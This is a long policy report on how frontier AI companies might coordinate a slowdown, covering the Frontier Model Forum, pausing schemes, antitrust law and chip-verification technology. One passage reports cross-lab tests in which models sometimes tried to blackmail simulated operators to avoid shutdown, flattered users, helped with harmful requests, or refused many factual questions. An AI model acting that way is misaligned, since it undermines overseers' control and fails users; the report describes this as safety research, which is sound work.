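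Most of the Forum's output is guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Their subjects include biosafety thresholds, outside assessments and the security of AI agents. None of the titles mentions pausing or pacing, though a 2024 brief covers measuring training compute, which any limit on training would require. The Forum also manages a $12 million research fund. One grant helped fund a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research, which developers can use to see how much help their models would give.

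Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without such a scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently. Companies that wanted to slow down together would have the same problem rating dangerous models, so agreeing on a scale for jailbreaks is useful practice.

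The Forum has no apparent power to inspect a member, fine it or stop a training run. Early on, Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the group "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules. The members also don't share unreleased models with one another (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Since the members fund and govern the Forum, it could gain stronger powers only with their consent.

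SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was not a member of the Forum in July 2026, and there is no sign that it has joined since. The Forum announced when Amazon and Meta joined, but had not announced SpaceX as a member by September. SpaceX was also not among the five member companies that praised the jailbreak scale at its release, though that alone would be weak evidence, because Meta, a member, was missing too. SpaceX does take part in some joint commitments. On 29 September, xAI signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

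### Companies testing each other's models

In an interview with The Economist published on 23 July, Musk proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. They would also get a week or two of early access to each other's new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would step in only if a company reported a problem that the developer was not addressing. Musk wanted this to begin immediately.

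Brundage's second proposal in effect answers the first half of this. Competitors already have a place to talk about safety, and Musk's company could apply to join it. Reviewing unreleased models would be new, though OpenAI and Anthropic came close in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

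Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators to avoid being shut down.

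OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

Rivals can therefore examine each other's models and publish unflattering results about both. But the models were already public, so no release depended on the results. Musk's reviewers would see a model while its developer could still hold it back, and would have a commercial reason to find fault with it. They would also learn how strong the model was before customers did, which might make them hurry. A review just before release would come too late to prevent accidents during training and testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

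An independent evaluator could avoid the conflict of interest, and experts seem to prefer that option. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which having one company scrutinize another was among the least popular ideas, though more people agreed with it than disagreed. Employees of AI companies liked it better than academics or people from civil society did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

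### Coordinated pausing

In a 2023 paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a five-step scheme for responding to the discovery of a dangerous model. It covers what other AI companies should do when one company finds such a model, which most safety testing does not address.

1. Developers or outside experts test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
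2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
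5. Everyone resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The 2023 open letter demanded a pause of at least six months regardless of test results, whereas this scheme requires a pause only after a failed test. The scheme also makes it easier for companies to be honest about dangers. A company has a reason not to look too hard for them if pausing alone would mean losing ground to its rivals, but it doesn't fall behind if they all pause.

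Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer, by publishing the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | The developer | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
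| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

They consider the voluntary version clearly the weakest. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it would do a lot of good and could realistically happen. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation able to act as the auditor, ARC Evals, which is now METR. They also recommended that the Frontier Model Forum require its members to commit to pausing, but the Forum's three membership criteria still don't include this.

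### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX had all accepted METR as their mutual auditor before August 2026, METR would have had to decide whether the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities counted as a failed test. Waiting for better evidence would have let training continue, while acting at once might have stopped four companies over a false alarm. Alaga and Schuett want the threshold to be high enough that pauses are rare and low enough to catch every dangerous model, but they leave the level for others to set.

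OpenAI would then have had to pause "similar" models. In reality, most of the compute it took from Astra went to other models. The scheme allows a company to use idle chips for other work, but not on a model much like the one that failed. Similarity might mean a similar design, size, training data or amount of compute, and the paper does not specify which.

The scheme has a more serious problem when METR notifies the other three. To find out whether Anthropic has a model similar to Astra, somebody has to compare the secret designs of two competitors. An auditor with access to both could do this, but the comparison might not be very informative, since a model with a different design could be just as good at hacking. Giving Claude the same hacking test would make more sense. Anthropic might also have to restrict a model its customers were already using because a rival's unreleased model had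 failed. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's slowdown in August.

Resuming would be no easier. OpenAI itself decided when to restart its largest training run. Under the scheme, METR would have made that decision while all four companies waited, each losing money and pressing for a quick answer.

The companies would also share the consequences of each other's failures. Suppose each of the four trains two frontier models a year and one model in ten fails. The chance of at least one pause in a year is then 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. On average, three quarters of the failures that stop a company's work would be another company's. A careful company might resent these pauses, but one that had fallen behind might welcome them. Alaga and Schuett warn that if the companies used different auditors, some that were behind might even want to trigger a pause to catch up.

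A more modest agreement would avoid some of these problems. After a warning, each company would run the same test on its own strongest models within a fixed time and pause only those that failed. The companies would no longer need to define similarity, and a company with safer models could carry on. But the company that found the danger first might again fall behind by reporting it, so its rivals would have to believe that they could be next.

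### The legislators' letter and the planned standards body

On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, five state legislators called on frontier AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the companies to negotiate it jointly and outsiders to be able to verify it. All five were lead sponsors of their states' AI safety laws. Two are New York legislators, two are Illinois legislators, and Scott Wiener is a California state senator.

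The lawmakers wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace legislation, and they left the companies to decide the speed limit, the test and the penalty. Lawmakers rarely ask an industry to restrain itself before they have restrained it, and the request suggests that they expected little from Washington.

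Within three weeks, the companies gave their closest thing to an answer. On 12 September, Amodei called for joint limits, and on 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Between those dates, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

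The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, that plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, even as the employees who signed the July letter were asking the government to help companies coordinate.

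The new body would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting accidents, work out how companies should keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. These are useful preparations for a slowdown and, at least on paper, meet part of the legislators' request for verification. They do not limit the speed of AI development, so the legislators' request for pacing remains unmet.

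The model for the new body is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out the new body's enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers and ban them from the industry. It is effective because federal law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Unless Congress passed a similar law for AI, a company that disliked one of the new body's rulings could leave.

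### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or reduce output, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other kinds of cooperation. A joint slowdown somewhat resembles a cut in output, because subscribers would get weaker models than they would under competition. A court might still weigh the safety benefits, since the companies would not be setting prices or dividing up customers.

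But companies cannot count on safety as a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed not to race because racing is dangerous would seem to be making a similar argument.

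There is also good reason for legal suspicion of such agreements, because companies that can agree to slow down a dangerous technology can also agree to slow down one that would protect the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled that year.

Much of what the Frontier Model Forum does carries less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Warnings about jailbreaks and attempted thefts are similar. Companies can also publish test methods for anyone to use. The risk grows when they exchange release dates, prices or plans for future training, or decide together when everyone may resume after a pause.

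Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could sign its own contract with the Forum or an auditor instead of with its rivals. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, but stress that they are not experts in antitrust law. Courts sometimes treat separate contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy if each company joined because the others were joining, as an appeals court did in 2015 with Apple's contracts with book publishers. A company would have little reason to accept coordinated pausing unless its rivals did too, so separate contracts might not help much.

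On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies made the agreement mostly on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to a joint decision.

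Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements. This looks like the case's main weakness, because competitors may praise the same idea in public without agreeing to carry it out, and Altman's clearest promise that day was to let in outside evaluators. But even a weak lawsuit can make a company's lawyers nervous about the next meeting. The signed pacing framework that the legislators want, with limits and penalties, would give plaintiffs the evidence of an agreement that they now lack.

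### What an exemption would need

Amodei wrote in September that the government would need to issue an antitrust waiver before companies could coordinate their pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. A waiver from the Justice Department might not be enough, because the department's promise not to sue would not stop customers or state governments from suing. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Reliable protection would have to come from Congress.

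The government's use of the Defense Production Act during the COVID-19 pandemic is a precedent for coordination between AI companies. It let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment and gave them a defence against antitrust claims as long as they kept to an agreement that officials had approved and supervised. A version for AI could cover limits on training and on the use of new models in research, but not prices or customers. It could require officials to attend the meetings, and it could expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. Companies whose products the limits affected should also have a way to object.

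Not everyone thinks an exemption is necessary or wise. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request a ruse and propose rules for safety talks instead. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law allows enough cooperation or the agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings and test methods, which is most of what Brundage proposes for now. Under present law, though, companies would be taking a real risk if they signed a binding agreement to slow down.

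### Protection for the leading companies

Even a lawful industry body could help its founders at the expense of everyone else, because whoever defines a frontier model also decides who has to pay for tests and audits. According to the Chinese summary, some people in the industry worry about this, especially for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers might have to meet standards they had no part in writing. The Forum's membership rules create a small version of the same problem, since they require a record of safety work, which a new company can hardly have.

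Supporters can reply that the standards would apply only to the most capable models, so a small developer would pay nothing until it caught up. The three companies don't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments. Leaving them out makes the body look less like a barrier to newcomers, but it also makes a slowdown harder, because companies outside the body could keep going at full speed. If the limits later applied to those companies, they would want a say in setting them.

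The founders could publish draft standards for comment, as the Forum did with its jailbreak scale, and give outsiders a majority on the board. They could also base every threshold on what a model can do rather than who made it. The founders would lose some control, so their willingness to accept these measures would be a fair test of their motives. A body needs such precautions if it can certify auditors or delay a competitor's model, but hardly needs them if it only passes on warnings about jailbreaks.

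## Technology for checking that a slowdown is kept

Companies that agreed to slow down would each want evidence that the others were doing so. Auditors can supply some of it by reading records and questioning staff, but they see many secrets, and a company determined to cheat could give them false records. Brundage's third proposal is that AI companies pay for verification technology, meaning hardware, software and inspection methods that let one party check what another's AI chips are doing. According to Prime, he compares it with the technology governments developed during the Cold War to control nuclear weapons.

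Brundage wants companies to be able to prove that their chips only run existing models rather than train new ones, that the chips are in a particular place, and that the model they deploy at scale is the one testers examined. A company needs all three because, even if it proves that one data centre trains nothing, it could be training models on chips it has moved to a building nobody inspects, and the data centre itself might be running a dangerous model that nobody has tested.

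*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that Brundage co-wrote, divides the job differently, into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that companies describe their declared work accurately, and that there is no undeclared work on the chips they know about or in hidden data centres.

### Whether the chips are training a new model

Training and inference can use the same chips, but the chips communicate differently. In large training runs, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange enormous amounts of data to keep combining the changes each has calculated. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer requests by itself, so little more than text has to pass in and out of the group.

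The least intrusive way to tell the two apart is workload classification:

1. The company declares what each part of the data centre is doing.
2. Instruments record power use, network traffic or how busy the chips are.
3. Software compares the recordings with patterns typical of training and of inference.
4. The inspector receives the result and asks about any part that does not match the declaration.

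The inspector never sees the model, the code or the customers' requests. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a company may be able to disguise one kind of work as another without losing much performance, so classification is more likely to catch undeclared work by a careless company than by a determined one.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Engineers would divide the data centre into groups of chips, each large enough to run a model, and connect the groups only by slow links. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each group has to send two bytes per parameter after every training step. Over a link that carries one gigabyte a second, this would take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. A run of 100,000 steps would spend more than six years sending data. The same link could carry about 250 million tokens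 of text a second, far more than the group could generate, so customers would not notice a difference.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such limits promising, because they seem harder to get around than other simple measures and engineers could probably build them with existing technology. It also describes many drawbacks. The limits suit current methods of pretraining language models, and would work less well if developers learned to train with less communication. They don't stop a company from training a small model within one group. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, before the developer updates the model using the results.

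A more basic difficulty in checking a slowdown of automated research is that AI agents plan experiments and write code by running inference. A company could prove that its data centre trains nothing while agents there design the next model, which the company would then train elsewhere. Inspectors would have to know which model the chips run and what it is working on.

Network taps could provide that much detail. A tap is a device on a cable that copies the data passing through. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre, either inside it or at its connection to the outside world. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for agreements between rival states, would use taps like this:

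1. The taps calculate a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes at all, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
2. The inspector receives the hashes. The company keeps the data.
3. The company lists which job each stretch of traffic belonged to.
4. The inspector picks some of the traffic at random.
5. The company loads the original data into an isolated computer on its own premises, which compares the data with the hashes and runs the job again to see whether it gives the recorded result.
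6. The isolated computer releases only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as "matches" or "does not match".

The company cannot replace incriminating data afterwards, because the new data would have different hashes. The inspector learns when the chips exchanged data and whether the sampled jobs were what the company declared. Models, code and customer data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

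Neither of two rival governments is likely to trust a data tap that contains the other's processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust. In the draft design, several simple devices from different suppliers calculate the same hashes, so a manipulated device's hashes would not match the others.

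Ordinary networks already use taps, but nobody has shown that the whole system works in a frontier data centre. Rerunning a job is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips, and the software has to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by a different model. According to Baker and colleagues, proving from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared work is still an open problem.

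### Where the chips are

A signal takes time to travel, so the delay before a chip answers shows how far away it can be at most. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
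4. Several servers repeat this from other places. The chip must be in the area where all their distance limits overlap.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply from a chip after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. Detours and heavy traffic can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is, never nearer. A chip in Singapore, about 10,000 kilometres away, could not reply in less than 100 milliseconds.

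According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), these measurements can usually identify only the country a chip is in, although a server close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. To reveal less, a suitably designed chip could work out its own position and tell the inspector only that it is in a permitted area. The weak point is the chip's secret key, because somebody who extracted it could answer from a different place. The paper therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key than current chips have.

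Of Brundage's three facts, chip location is probably the closest to being checkable in practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary form of location checking already works on NVIDIA's H100 chips and that NVIDIA is developing its own version. Manufacturers could add it to chips already in use through a software update. Demand comes mainly from governments that want to enforce chip export rules, and they often need to know only which country a chip is in.

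Verifying a slowdown would require locating chips more precisely than a distant server can, because the server cannot distinguish a chip in an inspected data centre from one in an undeclared building across the street. Inspectors can count the chips in the data centres they visit, so location checks are more useful for detecting when chips have been moved from where they should be. These checks cannot show what the chips are being used for.

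### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A company could have a cautious model tested and then use a more capable one. To rule this out, inspectors can compare hashes of the two models' weights. The inspectors also need to know that the company calculated the hashes honestly, which is the purpose of a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses such environments as follows:

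1. The environment starts up and signs a statement of what software it has loaded. Outsiders check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the software with an approved version.
2. The company sends in its model in encrypted form. The environment decrypts the model and calculates its hash.
3. The environment runs the agreed tests and signs a certificate that ties the result to the tests and to the model's hash.
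4. When the company puts the model into use, the environment calculates the hash again and refuses to run the model if it does not match.
5. With each answer, users get evidence of which model wrote it and how that model did in the tests.

Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation. The inspector learns the test results and can recognise the model later, but never gets the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the environment calculates the hash once at startup and reuses it for every answer until the next restart, so it does not have to reread all the weights each time.

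Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour, because a model's instructions and tools also affect what it does. The proofs in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* therefore cover the model's standing instructions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to an AI system that assesses grant applications, and its attestations also cover the software and security settings. A public agency would have to publish hashes of the approved configuration in advance, so that it could not secretly change the rules later. Each attestation also includes a fresh number and a time, which prevents anyone from presenting an old one as new.

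A strict comparison can also reject a harmless change. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different hash. *Attestable Audits* lets the environment compress the model and certify that the compressed version came from the original. Somebody still has to decide how well the test results for one version apply to the other.

Much of this technology is already on sale. Processors and AI chips can prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A feature called confidential computing can also show what code is running inside a protected part of the chip. American companies that trusted the same chipmaker could probably use these features to check one another fairly soon. A Chinese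 inspector would have less reason to trust a certificate that depends on an American manufacturer. Baker and colleagues also warn that governments might have to replace insecure chips.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A company could give its customers the tested model while its researchers used a stronger one on other machines. For example, certificates from customer-facing machines would not show whether Anthropic was keeping its 14-day promise about new models.

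### Large runs and small experiments

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the performance of an H100. Chips often have to wait for data, so assume they reach 40% of their top speed. In a day of 86,400 seconds they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

The table compares a training run of 10^27 operations with a research experiment of 10^24.

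| Work | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, 10^27 operations | 100,000 | 290 days |
| The same run | 10,000 | 2,900 days (about 8 years) |
| Experiment, 10^24 operations | 10,000 | 3 days |
| The same experiment | 1,000 | 29 days |

The training run would be hard to hide. It occupies the whole data centre for 290 days, and 100,000 such chips with their cooling use more electricity than 100,000 American homes. An inspector would be unlikely to miss a company that stopped serving customers for that long or built a second data centre of that size. But the experiment needs only a tenth of the chips for three days, which a company might easily explain as maintenance or a quiet weekend.

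Rough measurements make this difference even larger. Inspectors could estimate a company's total computing from power meters and subtract the work it has declared. If their estimate could be wrong by 5%, the company could secretly use 5,000 chips. Those chips would need almost 16 years for a 10^27 run but six days for a 10^24 experiment.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The smallest such project would use about 2,000 chips for 60 days and perform 4 × 10^24 operations, enough for four of the experiments. The limit protects universities and small companies from surveillance, but it also exempts much of the research that produces better methods, and those methods make every permitted training run more productive.

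Complete records would help much more than power meters. Over 90 days, the company's chips perform nine million chip-days of work, and the experiment takes up about 29,000 of them, or 0.3%. If taps have recorded everything, the inspector can check about 930 chip-days at random and have a 95% chance of including at least one from the experiment. An experiment one hundredth as large would require about 93,000 checks, which is too many for people, though software might manage it.

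The inspector may not need to be 95% sure of catching cheating. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* uses a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If that loss is five times the expected gain from the experiment, a 20% chance of detection removes the benefit, and 70 checks provide that chance. So penalties can partly make up for sparse checking, but only if cheats believe that somebody will impose them.

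A check can fail even when no one has cheated, because of a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the checking software. If the system made a million checks a day and one in 100,000 failed this way, inspectors would get ten false alarms daily. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every alarm as a violation, but if they ignored all of them, a cheat would have a ready excuse. The draft design therefore calls for tests to measure how often such errors occur, and for a procedure, agreed beforehand, that gives investigators more and more information until they know the cause.

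Random checks also depend on a rule that separates forbidden work from permitted work. Even if the isolated computer confirmed exactly which code ran, people might still disagree about whether it served safety research. Taps also can't record work at a hidden site where none are installed. A site with one megawatt of power, enough to run and cool roughly 700 H100s, could finish the 10^24 experiment in about six weeks and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

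In November, Pachocki proposed another way to coordinate a slowdown, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and there are N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A limit on perplexity would also cover improvements from better methods, which a limit on compute misses. Companies would not have to find every small experiment if they could measure what the experiments had achieved. But inspectors would still have to know they were measuring the company's best model. Perplexity is also a poor guide to gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model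 much better at research without making it better at predicting text.

### What nuclear arms control offers

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched the gates of missile factories. The Soviet Union had to give up the SS-20 but could keep the SS-25, which was so similar that an SS-20 in a closed canister could pass as one. American inspectors measured the neutrons coming out of the canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the inspectors could tell them apart without seeing how either warhead worked.

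Later treaties also let inspectors count warheads on missiles while covers hid their exact shape. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts began developing devices that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and use an "information barrier" to show the inspector only whether it met agreed conditions. No treaty put these devices into use, but the isolated computer in the draft design for AI has the same purpose. It examines secret information and releases only a single answer.

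Governments can also find large data centres and count the chips inside, much as they counted missiles. Inspectors don't always have to find a secret training run. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of cheating, as it does in nuclear inspections.

Checking AI chips is harder than checking warheads because a chip can switch from serving customers to training a model between inspections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes computing power as much more dual-use than the materials for nuclear weapons. A ban on chips would stop drug research and translation along with dangerous training, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use the chips, which is harder than counting them. Secrecy is also more important than in nuclear inspections, because a thief can steal a model just by copying its weights.

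Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that the temptation to cheat is enormous because whoever continues could take the lead. The point about concealment applies much more to small runs than to the largest ones. The point about temptation is harder to answer, because a few hidden warheads would have changed little between countries that each had thousands, while one hidden discovery about training could improve every model that followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interprets Anthropic's remarks to mean that the history of arms control is an inadequate model.

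Time may be the greatest difference between nuclear and AI verification. The US began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear tests, in 1959, four years before the treaty that banned most of them. Another treaty, which limited the size of underground tests, was signed in 1974. American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, and the treaty took effect two years later. Supporters of AI verification like these examples because engineers started work before governments had agreed on the final terms, but governments were also slow to trust the results. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, which would leave about two years for similar work on AI.

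### Could inspectors start today?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, argues that governments would not have to wait for any of this technology. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, messages, code and records of chip use. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. Inspectors could search them with AI, question employees and examine the hardware.

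According to the commentary, this would be enough to enforce quite detailed rules. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they were used to make models more capable. They could also limit how long agents work unsupervised and stop agents from starting training runs. Governments would look for hidden data centres by comparing chip makers' sales records with the number of chips counted, and by checking satellite images and electricity use.

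AI Frontiers argues that AI secrets are already unsafe, in response to the objection that no company or government would show a rival so much. Researchers change employers and take knowledge with them, spies can bribe or threaten staff, and AI companies are hard to defend against hackers. A country that refused inspections and raced ahead would probably lose its secrets anyway.

This reply goes too far, because a spy may get some documents at considerable risk, while an official inspector could read almost everything every day. American and Chinese companies would each be giving their methods to a government that supports their competitors. A government frightened enough by AI might accept that, and AI Frontiers assumes a severe shock of this kind. Without one, the demand for openness could prevent an agreement.

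IFP says none of the privacy-preserving tools in its report is mature. The report covers data centre meters, security features in chips, repeated computations and "AI inspectors", which would read a company's secrets, report only whether it had broken the agreement and then have their memory wiped. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that skilled cheats could get around checks built into chips or attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest using several largely independent checks to back each other up, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence services. These three need much less new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal group of conspirators.

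The two sides disagree more about how much access inspectors would get than about what they could find. IFP accepts that a government might be able to enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, and that reliable international agreements might be possible now with large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. It worries that without better tools, governments could enforce only very blunt rules, and pacing AI would become "a euphemism for pausing it".

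How easily a slowdown can be checked depends on the rule. Inspectors with enough access could use existing methods to enforce a ban on training runs of 10^27 operations in known data centres. They would find it much harder to enforce a rule that permits safety research but slows automated work on new training methods. If they checked the largest jobs first, they would miss many experiments of 10^24 operations. Inspectors who read the plan for an experiment and talk to the researchers may learn more about its purpose than they could from any power meter. Enforcing that kind of rule would currently mean relying on either inspectors who see nearly everything or technology that nobody has proved secure.

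A new device that reports on chips might leak secrets, and one that can also switch them off would give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues want any shutdown to require approval from several parties.

### Pilot projects and who pays for them

Brundage wrote in August that AI companies could speed up this work by funding and joining pilot projects, but that, as far as he knew, they had not done so. The same month, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers working on the technology.

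*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is adding network taps to a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and building a system that repeats some of the computations to check them. It is also working on power measurements and on ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. The firm asks companies and governments which facts they most want to prove, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

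The start-up Lucid Computing is testing whether attackers can defeat such systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a working cluster on which engineers install several checks to support a claim, such as that the cluster ran only inference in a given period. Independent specialists then attack the system using methods they choose themselves, without showing Lucid their plan in advance. The results become public even if the system fails. The cluster uses H100 servers, according to Amodo, and a government pays for the attackers. A failed test might reveal more than a successful demonstration by the manufacturer, because a cheating company would also look for weaknesses.

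Neither firm names a frontier AI company as a funder or participant in its pilot. Brundage's remark therefore still seems to apply to projects that check how companies use their chips, though companies may support some work without announcing it. Google DeepMind's August pilot comes close, since an outside evaluator tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, but it protected the secrets of a test and did not check what Google's chips were doing. Anthropic promised in June that its Anthropic Institute would do research and help build systems that developers could use to verify a slowdown. NVIDIA's work on location checks is perhaps the most practical contribution from a large company, but NVIDIA is a chipmaker, not one of the frontier AI companies Brundage was addressing.

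*Verification for International AI Governance* estimated in July 2025 that governments could verify compliance with rules for AI data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. They would need special monitoring hardware and a data centre, checked by both sides, for analysing secret data. More than a year later, IFP found barely 50 people working on technical AI verification worldwide, even by some optimistic counts. Cankaya calls verification an orphaned problem in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Researchers met for two days in Berkeley to discuss what to build first and how to get it into use.

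The cost of hardware is a major obstacle for such a small field. IFP estimates that one advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. Such a cluster would probably cost more than the Frontier Model Forum's entire $12 million research fund. IFP wants industry, donors and the US government to form a consortium that would pay for shared equipment, offer prizes and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders can verify.

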